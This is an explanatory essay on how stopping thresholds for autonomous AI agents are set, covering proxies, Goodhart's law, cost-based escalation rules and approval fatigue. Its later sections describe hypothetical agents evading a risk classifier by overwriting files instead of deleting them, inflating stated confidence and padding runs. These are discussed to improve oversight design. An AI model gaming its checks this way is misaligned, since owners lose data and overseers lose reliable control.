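# Stopping thresholds for autonomous AI agents: Goodhart's law and the difficulty of setting limits on autonomy

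## What a stopping threshold is and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Suppose someone tells an agent to clean up a folder of old documents. After moving some files and deleting others, it reaches one called "accounts_old_2", which may be a stale copy of something the owner keeps elsewhere or the only record of a year's expenses. The agent can delete the file or stop and ask.

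The agent's designers want to prevent a deletion that would do harm, but nothing in the file shows whether it would, so they use something they can measure. For example, a second program might score every deletion from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks. If the designers then pick 50 as the limit, the agent asks about any deletion that scores above 50 and goes ahead with the rest. That number is a stopping threshold, the value of a measured quantity at which an agent must halt, ask a person or hand over. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Passing the decision from the agent to a person is called escalation.

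The threshold can be wrong in two ways. If the agent asks about a stale copy, it has made a false stop, because it halted when it could safely have continued. If it deletes the only record of the expenses, it has made a missed stop. Both terms concern harm, whereas overreach means acting outside what the user authorised. An agent that went on to tidy the neighbouring folder would be overreaching even if everything it deleted there was junk.

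Users notice a false stop immediately because they have to type "yes" before the agent continues, but a missed stop can stay hidden until, for example, a tax return is due. Designers therefore probably hear much more about false stops.

### What existing thresholds measure

The simplest limits are caps on what the agent consumes. Anthropic lets developers who build on its Claude Code agent cap the number of turns (rounds in which the model produces output and the software runs any tools the model called) and the dollars a run may cost. Docker's *Budget* page describes caps on money, working time and tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Consumption serves as a proxy for whether a run has gone astray, because long or expensive runs often have.

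Spending caps are a little looser than they look. Anthropic's software checks spending against the cap only after each response arrives, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop. In Docker's version, a model with no listed price adds nothing to the spending total. The larger weakness is that the amount an agent consumes has little to do with the harm it does. For example, an agent can delete the only copy of the accounts in one step, at almost no cost.

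A threshold can also be based on how much money an action moves. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight before an agent makes payments or authorises large refunds. The amount is a proxy for the size of the possible loss, and it works well when the loss is financial.

Other systems use the model's stated confidence. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI Documentation* describes a service from Amazon's cloud business that sends predictions below a chosen confidence to human reviewers. The customer can move the cutoff to trade accuracy against cost. In an example on its public-sector blog, AWS lets an agent approve routine renewals of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, only if the model's confidence reaches 92% and the applicant's income has not changed. Confidence is used as an estimate of the probability that the agent is right, which works only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 92 in 100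 of the decisions given 92% confidence turn out correct. Even calibrated confidence doesn't measure how much harm the other eight would do. A 92% chance that a file is a duplicate seems high enough to delete a holiday photo, but not financial accounts. The income condition in the SNAP example avoids this problem by sending every case with changed income to a caseworker, whatever the model's confidence.

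A risk score from a second model comes closer to measuring harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a system in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action before it runs for destructive effects, such as the mass deletion of files. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, describes broader monitoring that flags anomalies during a run and then either halts the agent or escalates to a person. These checks are a proxy for harm only as far as the harm is apparent from the action and its context. Neither would show, for example, whether the owner has another copy of "accounts_old_2" on a drive in their desk.

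Some limits count refusals or failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked it repeatedly, and OpenAI's guide suggests handing a customer to a person after the agent has failed several times to understand the request. The count is a proxy for whether the agent is stuck or keeps trying to do something it should not. It misses an agent whose harmful action gets through on the first attempt, because that agent's count is still zero.

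Reversibility is the last of the common measures, and it is a proxy for how much harm a mistake would do. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps an operator informed during medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. OpenAI's guide has developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk on similar grounds, and also on the permissions it needs and the money it can move. For the folder, this suggests a sensible rule that the agent can move files to the recycle bin freely but must ask before emptying it. The proxy fails when the damage happens before anyone reverses the action, as when a file needed for a tax return is restored a week after the deadline.

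### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the standard worry about proxies, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used that result as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since it could rely on interest rates instead if the demand for money was predictable.

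Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart thought the new regime itself explained much of the breakdown. It encouraged banks to compete for deposits, and they raised deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

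Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, remained predictable. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. Estimates of money demand failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the estimate for the central bank's preferred indicator. He made a joke of this in a footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's memoir gives a blunter version without "tend to", and he is somewhat bemused there that a minor footnote made his public reputation. His observation was about a few turbulent years, and critics at the time blamed the British breakdown on lax monetary policy.

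The popular wording came two decades later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Keith Hoskin, who had attached Goodhart's name to nearly the same sentence in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any one student. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the cruder example of exam results, which correlate with knowledge until students have enough reason to cheat.

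The 1975 version fits stopping thresholds better. The clean-up agent's risk score is an instrument of control, as broad money was, and nobody gives the agent the target of keeping it low. The pressure on the score comes indirectly, from whatever pushes the agent to finish the folder. This is usually called optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for high scores, through training, choice among many options or repeated attempts. Here the process is searching for high scores for finished work, and the limit is an obstacle to getting them.

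### Three causes of failure

People often say "Goodhart" whenever a limit lets something bad through. That runs together three different faults, which call for different repairs.

Suppose the folder holds 1,000 files and the owner needs 20 of them. With the cutoff at 50, the agent asks about 60 files, of which 15 are needed and 45 are junk. It deletes the rest, including 5 the owner needs, so there are 5 missed stops and 45 false stops.

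First, the cutoff can be badly chosen. If the designers had picked 90 because it sounded alarming enough, the agent might have asked about three files and deleted most of the 20. The score would still have ranked the files just as well, so fixing this fault only requires changing the cutoff.

The second is a measure that was noisy from the start. If the score depends only on file names and dates, then "accounts_old_2" gets the same score whether or not another copy exists, and no cutoff will separate the two cases. Designers need a better measure, perhaps one that compares file contents. Until then, the errors at least occur at a steady rate, which designers can estimate from a sample and plan around.

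In the third case, the agent's own optimisation changes what the measure means. Suppose the developer trains the agent to finish more folders per hour, every question counts as a delay, and the scoring program rates deletions accurately but gives edits low scores. Training will then favour an agent that clears space by overwriting files with blank ones. These actions score 10, so the agent overwrites the accounts without asking. The cutoff hasn't changed, and the scoring program still rates deletions as accurately as before, but a score of 10 no longer means that a file is almost certainly junk. The agent may not have intended to evade anything, because training reinforces any habit that increases the number of folders finished.

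Only this third fault is a Goodhart failure in the strict sense, where optimisation causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant also define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, but they include a case that arises from noise. In their simplest model, a regulator cannot observe the true goal, G(s), for a state of the world s, and so permits every state whose measured value M(s) exceeds a cutoff c. They count this as selection pressure because states that exceed a high cutoff do so partly through error in their favour, so a noisy measure becomes a Goodhart problem as soon as anyone selects on it. This is one of their four variants of the law.

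The narrower usage is still worth keeping for agents. Designers can measure the errors in a score before any agent has trained against it, but the error rate may change once a search starts to select for those errors.

Telling the faults apart requires a record of actions from before the optimisation pressure began. If the score did badly on those actions, it was always noisy. If it did well on them and still does well now, the cutoff is wrong. If it did well then but does badly now, optimisation is the likely cause, though the owner may simply have moved on from holiday photos to accounts. Ruling that out requires running an agent without the pressure on the same new files. Goodhart reasoned in roughly the same way. Money demand was departing from its expected pattern everywhere, but the chosen measure did worst, which suggested that control was the cause.

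### Why a stricter limit is not always safer

If the cutoff for the 1,000 files is lowered from 50 to 20, the agent asks about 250 files, of which 19 are needed and 231 are junk. Missed stops fall from 5 to 1, and false stops rise from 45 to 231. Tightening the cutoff on an imperfect score nearly always has this effect, because the agent must also ask about every file that scores between 20 and 50, needed or junk, so only a better measure reduces both errors together.

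Most owners would accept 186 more false stops to save four files they need if each stop only took a few seconds, but frequent requests for approval also change how people behave. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode says that Claude Code's default of asking before every file write and command made it impossible to start a large task and walk away, and that some developers turned the checks off, using an option with "dangerously" in its name. A less visible reaction is to leave the checks on but stop reading the requests. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval pile up. Both companies sell products that promise fewer interruptions, so their claims alone don't establish how often this happens.

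Suppose the owner, facing 250 questions, switches the strict limit off at the outset with probability p, and the agent then deletes all 20 needed files. The expected loss under the strict limit is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 20, or 1 + 19p files. The looser limit loses 5, assuming the owner leaves it on despite its 60 questions. The strict limit therefore has the higher expected loss once p exceeds 4/19, or about one in five. Different invented numbers would move that point, but any limit gives no protection while it is switched off.

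### What each kind of evidence can establish

Given stated assumptions, theory can prove which cutoff minimises loss when the costs and probabilities are known, or under what conditions optimising a proxy must make it stop tracking the goal. It cannot supply the costs and probabilities, and often even the owner of the accounts could not say what the accounts are worth.

Researchers can run the same agent on the same folder with and without the pressure to finish, and so show that the pressure caused a change. They can rarely show this from logs of ordinary use. However, the files in these experiments are made up, and the models tested go out of date within months. In experiments on people, researchers can plant a dangerous request among harmless ones and count how many reviewers catch it. But those reviewers are not guarding their own files, and they usually know they are being studied, which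 could make them more or less careful.

Observing deployed agents shows how they work with real files and impatient users, but it is weakest at detecting unnecessary and missed stops. When the agent asks and the user refuses, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm, and a missed stop appears in the record only if someone notices it. The companies that run the agents also hold most of the logs and decide what to publish.

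People have decades of experience with stopping rules under heavy losses in vehicles, financial markets and purchasing departments, but not yet in AI agents. In those older settings, the people who adapted to the rules were mostly drivers, traders and officials. Their history can show that limits provoke workarounds and what those workarounds look like, but experiments on models are needed to show whether a language model under pressure finds the same ones.

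## Theory: the best threshold when nothing reacts to it

Suppose the clean-up agent can estimate the probability that deleting "accounts_old_2" is safe, and that neither the agent nor the owner behaves differently because a threshold exists. The best threshold then depends on two costs, which *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares for AI agents. Asking a person costs c_l, the value of the time they spend answering. A wrong action costs c_w, which is larger than c_l, and a correct action costs nothing.

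If the agent is right with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. Asking costs c_l whatever p is. Acting is therefore at least as cheap as asking when

(1 − p)c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

The paper's first theorem is that 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The exception is that two thresholds have the same expected cost if the agent's confidence never falls between them. If answering takes $5 of the owner's time (c_l) and reconstructing the accounts would cost $500 (c_w), the threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 0.99.

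The formula also works backwards, so any cutoff implies a ratio of costs. The 92% in AWS's food-assistance example is right only if a wrong approval costs 12.5 times as much as a caseworker's review. A designer who picks a round number makes the same kind of assumption without writing it down.

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should choose a class only when that class has a probability above 1 − c. The paper also notes that the system doesn't need the exact probability. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. An estimation error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side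 of the threshold.

In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* added a third option, asking the user. His program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked, or did nothing. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the best option changes where the lines cross. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Both depend on what the user is attending to, because an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else.

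The third option matters for the clean-up agent because it can leave a file where it is. Suppose a junk file left in place costs the owner $1. Leaving a file never costs more than that, so the agent should never spend $5 of the owner's time on a question. It should delete the file if (1 − p) × $500 is less than p × $1, which requires p above about 0.998, and otherwise leave it alone. The two-option rule produces far too many questions when skipping an action costs this little.

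### Errors in the costs and the confidence

The owner's figure of $500 is a guess. If a wrong deletion costs $50, the threshold should be 0.90, which allows up to a one in ten chance of error. If it costs $5,000, the threshold should be 0.999, which allows up to one in a thousand.

Underestimating the cost of a wrong deletion can waste more money than overestimating it. If the true cost is $50 and the agent uses a threshold of 0.99, it will ask about a file at p = 0.98, spending $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1. If the true cost is $5,000, it will delete a file at p = 0.99, taking an expected loss of $50 to save $5. A needless question wastes at most its $5 price, but the waste from a reckless action grows with the harm. An owner who thinks $50, $500 and $5,000 equally likely should therefore use the average, $1,850, which gives a threshold of about 0.997. Most of that average comes from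 the $5,000 case, so even a rough estimate of the worst case is worth making.

Errors in confidence have a similar effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem concerns an agent whose stated confidence is always off by the same amount μ, so that it reports p + μ. The agent acts when p + μ reaches the threshold, so its effective threshold is 1 − c_l/c_w − μ. The theorem states that expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. This happens because lowering the effective threshold from its best value switches some cases from asking to acting, and in all of them acting costs more than asking. The further the threshold moves, the larger that difference is in the newly switched cases. Raising the threshold switches cases from acting to asking, and expected cost rises in the same way.

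A confidence bias of 0.02 matters for the agent with the 0.99 threshold because the rule allows it only a 0.01 chance of error. If the agent overstates its confidence by 0.02, it starts acting at p = 0.97, where acting costs $15 in expectation and asking costs $5. If it understates its confidence by 0.02, it reports 0.98 even when it is certain to be right, so it asks about every file.

Real confidence errors are rarely constant. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. For the folder, that might mean one cutoff for photos and another for spreadsheets. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice".

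Checking the estimates also gets harder as the stakes rise. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without a mistake, so 300 flawless decisions are reasonable evidence that an agent's error rate is below 1%. For a threshold of 0.999, which requires an error rate below 0.1%, similar evidence requires someone to check about 3,000 decisions and find no mistakes.

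### Setting an error rate instead of a price

Some researchers don't assign penalties to errors. In selective prediction, a classifier answers some cases and declines the rest. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk, its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method in which the user sets an acceptable risk and the classifier declines enough cases to meet it with high probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the aim as maximizing coverage without exceeding the chosen risk.

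This suits an owner who cannot put a value on the accounts but will accept at most one wrong deletion in a hundred. However, the target gives every error equal weight, so wrongly deleting a year of accounts counts the same as wrongly deleting a blurry photo.

The target also applies to the average deletion, so an agent that was certain about 878 of the files could delete another 22 that it was only 60% sure of and still expect to meet the target. At $500 an error, each of those 22 deletions has an expected cost of $200, which the agent could have avoided by asking the owner a $5 question. A target error rate is easier to state than a price, but I don't think it can replace one when the files differ this much in value.

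### Rare dangers

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so even a good check can stop mostly safe actions. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check misses 10% of the dangerous actions and stops 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the check stops 90 of them. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 safe actions. Only 90 of the 1,089 actions it stops, or about 8%, are dangerous.

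Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises the share of stops that are correct. A check that caught all of them would be correct in 100 of 1,099 stops, or 9%. Cutting false stops from 1% to 0.1% of safe actions, without catching any more dangerous ones, would raise the share to about 47%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, but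 he did not test this.

By the cost rule, though, the check with the 8% hit rate is well worth its cost. At $5 a question and $500 an error, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. Each stop costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of about $41. Over the 100,000 actions, the questions cost $5,445 and the ten missed dangers cost $5,000, a total of $10,445. Never asking would cost $50,000, and asking about everything would cost $500,000. These figures assume that the owner reads every question with equal care.

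### Long tasks

In a long task, the agent's chance of success changes as it works, so it has to decide when to ask for help as well as whether to. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, which means choosing the best moment to stop watching and act. In its setup, a small "junior" language model writes an answer over T steps and can hand the task to a stronger "senior" model at any point. The mathematics would be the same if the helper were a person.

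After step t, the posterior B_t is the probability that the junior's finished answer will be correct, given everything observed so far. The evidence comes from signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next token. Each signal multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency in past successes to its frequency in past failures. If the odds start at 3 to 2, a probability of 0.60, and the first signal was half as common in past successes as in past failures, the odds fall to 3 to 4 and B_1 is about 0.43.

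Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the senior is right with probability q. Handing over now therefore costs γ + (1 − q)L in expectation, while finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L. A myopic rule compares only these two options and hands over when

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step, there are no further steps to pay for, so the threshold is q − γ/L. If the helper is always right, q is 1 and the threshold is the same as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's. If the helper is right 95% of the time, the threshold for the $5 question and the $500 error falls from 0.99 to 0.94, because asking no longer guarantees a good result.

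The myopic rule ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding. On average, another step doesn't change the estimate of success, but in any particular case it may show that the junior is about to fail or doesn't need help. The optimal rule accounts for this option by working backwards from the last step. Shaikh proves that the optimal rule is also a threshold on B_t at each step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, which is not true of real text.

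The optimal threshold can rise or fall during a task. The computing cost of the remaining steps is a reason to hand over early, while the value of further information is a reason to wait. In a simulation with 40 low-cost steps, the optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. The myopic threshold started at 0.828, above the junior's initial 0.60 chance of success, so the myopic rule handed over 62% of the queries at the first token. It got 93.4% of answers correct, compared with 96.0% for the optimal rule, and had higher computing costs. When Shaikh multiplied the cost of each step by ten, the optimal threshold stayed near 1 for the first half of the task, dropped to about 0.20 and then rose again.

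Those low early thresholds make sense only because a half-written answer harms nobody. A clean-up agent can safely put off deciding whether to stop if its next step is to open a file and compare it with another, but not if its next step is to empty the recycle bin.

Shaikh also ran a small experiment on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter model as the senior. The junior alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. At the start of an answer, the estimate of success ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about half the time, no better than chance. By the end, it did so 76% of the time. When tasks were handed over as soon as the estimate fell below 0.5, the senior received 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through, and the share solved rose to 74.7%. The two models together used slightly fewer tokens than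 the junior alone, but this count weights all tokens equally, even though the larger model needs more compute for each one.

The experiment used one constant threshold, so it did not test the changing thresholds that are the main theoretical result. Its most useful finding for setting limits may be that the helper, the senior model, solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed (56%), because the two models tended to struggle with the same problems. A designer who used the senior's overall success rate of 81% as q in the formula would make the junior hand over too often.

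Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested a threshold that lets a model give up at any point in its reasoning. It does so when its estimated chance of success falls below a fixed value assigned to the fallback, such as a human expert. They proved that, with exact estimates, this never does worse on average than always finishing. On competition mathematics, one small model got 16% of problems right. When it gave up on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best rival method. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed fallback value is a simplification, since a nearly solved problem can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

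### When reviewers are busy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed penalty for each question, but a person who receives many questions has less time for each. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks a person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty for asking. The agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. This gives some support to the failure counts in existing products, but only if their designers adjust the count to the burden of an interruption.

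*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) replaces the fixed confidence threshold with an estimate of the answer's value. The agent should ask a question if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the user's effort in answering. An agent that would leave the file alone whatever the owner replied has no reason to ask, however unsure it is. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

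A related field, learning to defer, trains a system to choose between deciding a case itself and sending it to an expert. In early work by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), the system learns to make predictions and to hand cases over at the same time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, added a queue of posts waiting for review. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Their system sends a post to review only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the machine outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold sends too many posts when reviewers are overloaded and too few when they are idle.

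*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding threshold for language models as 1 − M/c_e, where c_e is the cost of an error and M is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of making the queue longer. If an error costs $500 and a review costs $5, the threshold is 0.99 when the review delays nothing else. If the review also causes $20 of delay to other requests, M is $25 and the threshold falls to 0.95. On a busy afternoon, the agent should therefore delete some files that it would have asked about on a quiet morning, even though deleting them is no safer.

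That follows from the costs, but it means that anything that floods the queue, including a badly designed agent, lowers the threshold for every other request. When the queue is full, the system in this model must use the language model's answer, however doubtful. For an irreversible deletion, a designer would surely prefer the agent to wait, but the model doesn't allow that.

The queue also limits what the system can learn. Saketos and colleagues' system gets feedback on an answer only when it sends the case to an expert. If a few lucky results make its accuracy estimate too high for some kind of case, it stops sending those cases and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The danger of trusting raw confidence was clearest on medical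 exam questions. They had a model answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as its confidence. Even when all 20 agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the model's accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best algorithm.

### What the theory assumes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the costs as known and fixed. Their rule also evaluates each action separately, which fails when the harm depends on a combination of actions. If the owner has two copies of the accounts, deleting either one alone is safe, but deleting both loses the accounts. A well-calibrated agent could still be 0.999 confident that each deletion is safe. To avoid the loss, the agent has to recalculate its confidence in the second deletion after making the first, and a second agent working on the other copy might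 not know that it needs to recalculate.

The basic rule and the queueing model of Saketos and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right. Experiments are needed to measure how far real reviewers fall short. In the rarity example, the 1,089 questions cost $5,445 and catching all 90 dangerous actions saves $45,000, so the check pays for itself even if the reviewer catches only about one in eight of them. This supports keeping imperfect review, but a designer who counts on catching all 90 will badly underestimate the remaining losses.

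Designers usually measure calibration on past cases, and the theory assumes that it still holds when the agent applies the threshold. Both of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's theorems take as given the mix of cases and the relationship between stated confidence and success. Optimisation pressure can change both. The agent that learned to overwrite files changed the mix of cases, and another might learn to report 0.99 more often because high confidence lets it continue. The threshold would then be wrong even if the designers knew c_l and c_w exactly.

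## Theory: how optimisation breaks a threshold

Optimisation pressure can break a threshold in several ways, which the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe help to distinguish. In their model, a regulator permits every state s whose proxy M(s) passes a cutoff c. For the clean-up agent, the regulator is whoever sets the limit, s is the state of the folder after an action, and M(s) is a safety score, the risk score with its sign reversed. The goal G(s) is how safe that state really is.

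### The four variants

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The highest-scoring actions have usually benefited from lucky noise, so they tend to be less safe than they look. If true safety and the noise follow the same bell curve centred on zero, an action that scores 2 has an expected true safety of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, though, because a higher cutoff still raises average safety. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests the remedy "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score.

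The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the agent outside the range where the designers saw the proxy work. Suppose the scoring program adds one point of risk for each file in a batch, while the true risk of deleting k files at once is k + k²/100. For five files the true risk is 5.25 and the score is 5, so the score looks accurate in tests on small batches. For 200 files the true risk is 600 and the score is 200. An agent that is rewarded for finishing quickly will prefer large batches, where the score understates the risk most.

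The score can also be accurate for every case the designers saw but fail in cases where the world works differently. If the large files in past folders were nearly always old videos, the program may treat size as a sign that a file is safe to delete. An agent trying to free up space starts with the largest files, which might be full computer backups. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional errors to interpolation and extremal errors to extrapolation, and describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

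In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Logs might show that agents that wrote long explanations before deleting files made fewer mistakes, because careful agents both wrote more and checked more. If the designers then require 200 words before every deletion, an agent can write 200 words without checking anything, and the added length won't prevent mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. If more informative answers also tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

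In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's causes the collapse. The agent that learned to overwrite files with blank ones is an example, since its training rewarded finished folders and the limit was meant to protect the owner. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this variant. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, rewarding an agent for a low average risk score could lead it to pad its runs with trivial actions, which lowers the average without making any deletion safer.

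The word "adversarial" suggests an opponent who understands the rule. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses it this way, to describe a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and treats the models in its experiments as too weak to do so. But *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents can also cause these failures by accident, and simple arithmetic shows how easily that happens.

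### Choosing the best-paying permitted action

Suppose the true risk X of the available actions follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The risk score is X plus an independent error from the same distribution. The agent may take an action without asking if the score is 0 or less, which is true of half of all actions.

If the agent picks a permitted action at random, the limit works well. The mean true risk is −0.56, and 2.5% of permitted actions are harmful (true risk above 1), compared with 16% of all actions.

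Now suppose that riskier actions achieve more, perhaps because deleting more aggressively frees more space, and that the agent chooses whichever of n permitted actions achieves the most. It uses the score only to check which actions are permitted. Because riskier actions achieve more, it chooses the riskiest of the n.

| Actions to choose from (n) | Median true risk with the limit | Median true risk with no limit | Chance of harm with the limit |
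|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.38 | 2.46 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 3.20 | over 99.9% |

A shortcut gives these figures. The limit permits an action when its true risk, X, plus the error is at most 0, which means that X is at most minus the error. Because the bell curve is symmetric, minus the error is also a standard normal draw, Y. The permitted actions are therefore those where X is the smaller of X and Y, so their true risks are distributed like the smaller of two standard normal draws.

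The smaller of two draws exceeds x only if both do, so the probability is Q(x)², where Q(x) is the chance that one draw exceeds x. For x = 1, this is 0.159², or 2.5%. The chance that none of n permitted actions has a risk above x is (1 − Q(x)²)ⁿ, and the median of the highest risk is the x at which this equals one half. For n = 100, Q(x)² must be 0.0069, so Q(x) is 0.083 and x is 1.38.

The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, or even to know that the score contains errors. When it takes an action with a true risk of 1.38, the score must have been at least 1.38 too low, or the limit would have stopped it. Very risky actions get through only when the score is badly wrong about them, so an agent that searches the permitted actions for high reward is also searching for scoring errors. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the agent's selection has made ordinary regressional noise much worse.

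Routine testing could easily miss this, because the scoring program is as accurate as before and a reviewer who sampled permitted actions at random would still find 2.5% of them harmful. To see the problem, the reviewer has to sample the actions the agent took.

Tightening the cutoff gives limited protection. A cutoff of −1 permits only 24% of actions and lowers the mean risk of a random permitted action to −0.92, but the highest-reward action of 100 permitted ones still has a median risk of about 0.96. Weakening the link between reward and risk can do more. If reward were unrelated to risk, the highest-reward action of 1,000 permitted ones would be no riskier on average than a random one. Real tasks presumably fall between that case and the one in the table, so the table describes a bad case.

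### When agents adjust to the line

So far the agent has only chosen among actions, but it may also be able to change how an action looks to the scoring program, at some cost. The field of strategic classification studies this problem, usually with people rather than software agents. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), one player publishes a rule, and the other then alters its features if acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. The paper presents the problem as a consequence of Goodhart's law. Its example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

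*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which cases have values from 1 to 100 and qualify at 50 or above. Raising a value by one point lowers a case's payoff by 1/3, and acceptance adds 1, so climbing two points is worthwhile but climbing three is not. If the designer sets the cutoff at 50, unqualified cases at 48 and 49 will cross it. Raising the cutoff to 52 keeps out every unqualified case, but cases at 50 and 51, which do qualify, must then raise their values to be accepted, which lowers their payoffs by 2/3 and 1/3.

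For the clean-up agent, the value could be the amount of evidence it supplies that a file is junk. The agent can easily make up a small shortfall with evidence that proves nothing, so weak cases gather at the threshold, much as people's purchases cluster just below purchasing limits. If the designer responds by requiring more evidence, the stricter rule catches the padded cases but also adds false stops, because agents that have found real junk must either supply unneeded evidence or stop and ask.

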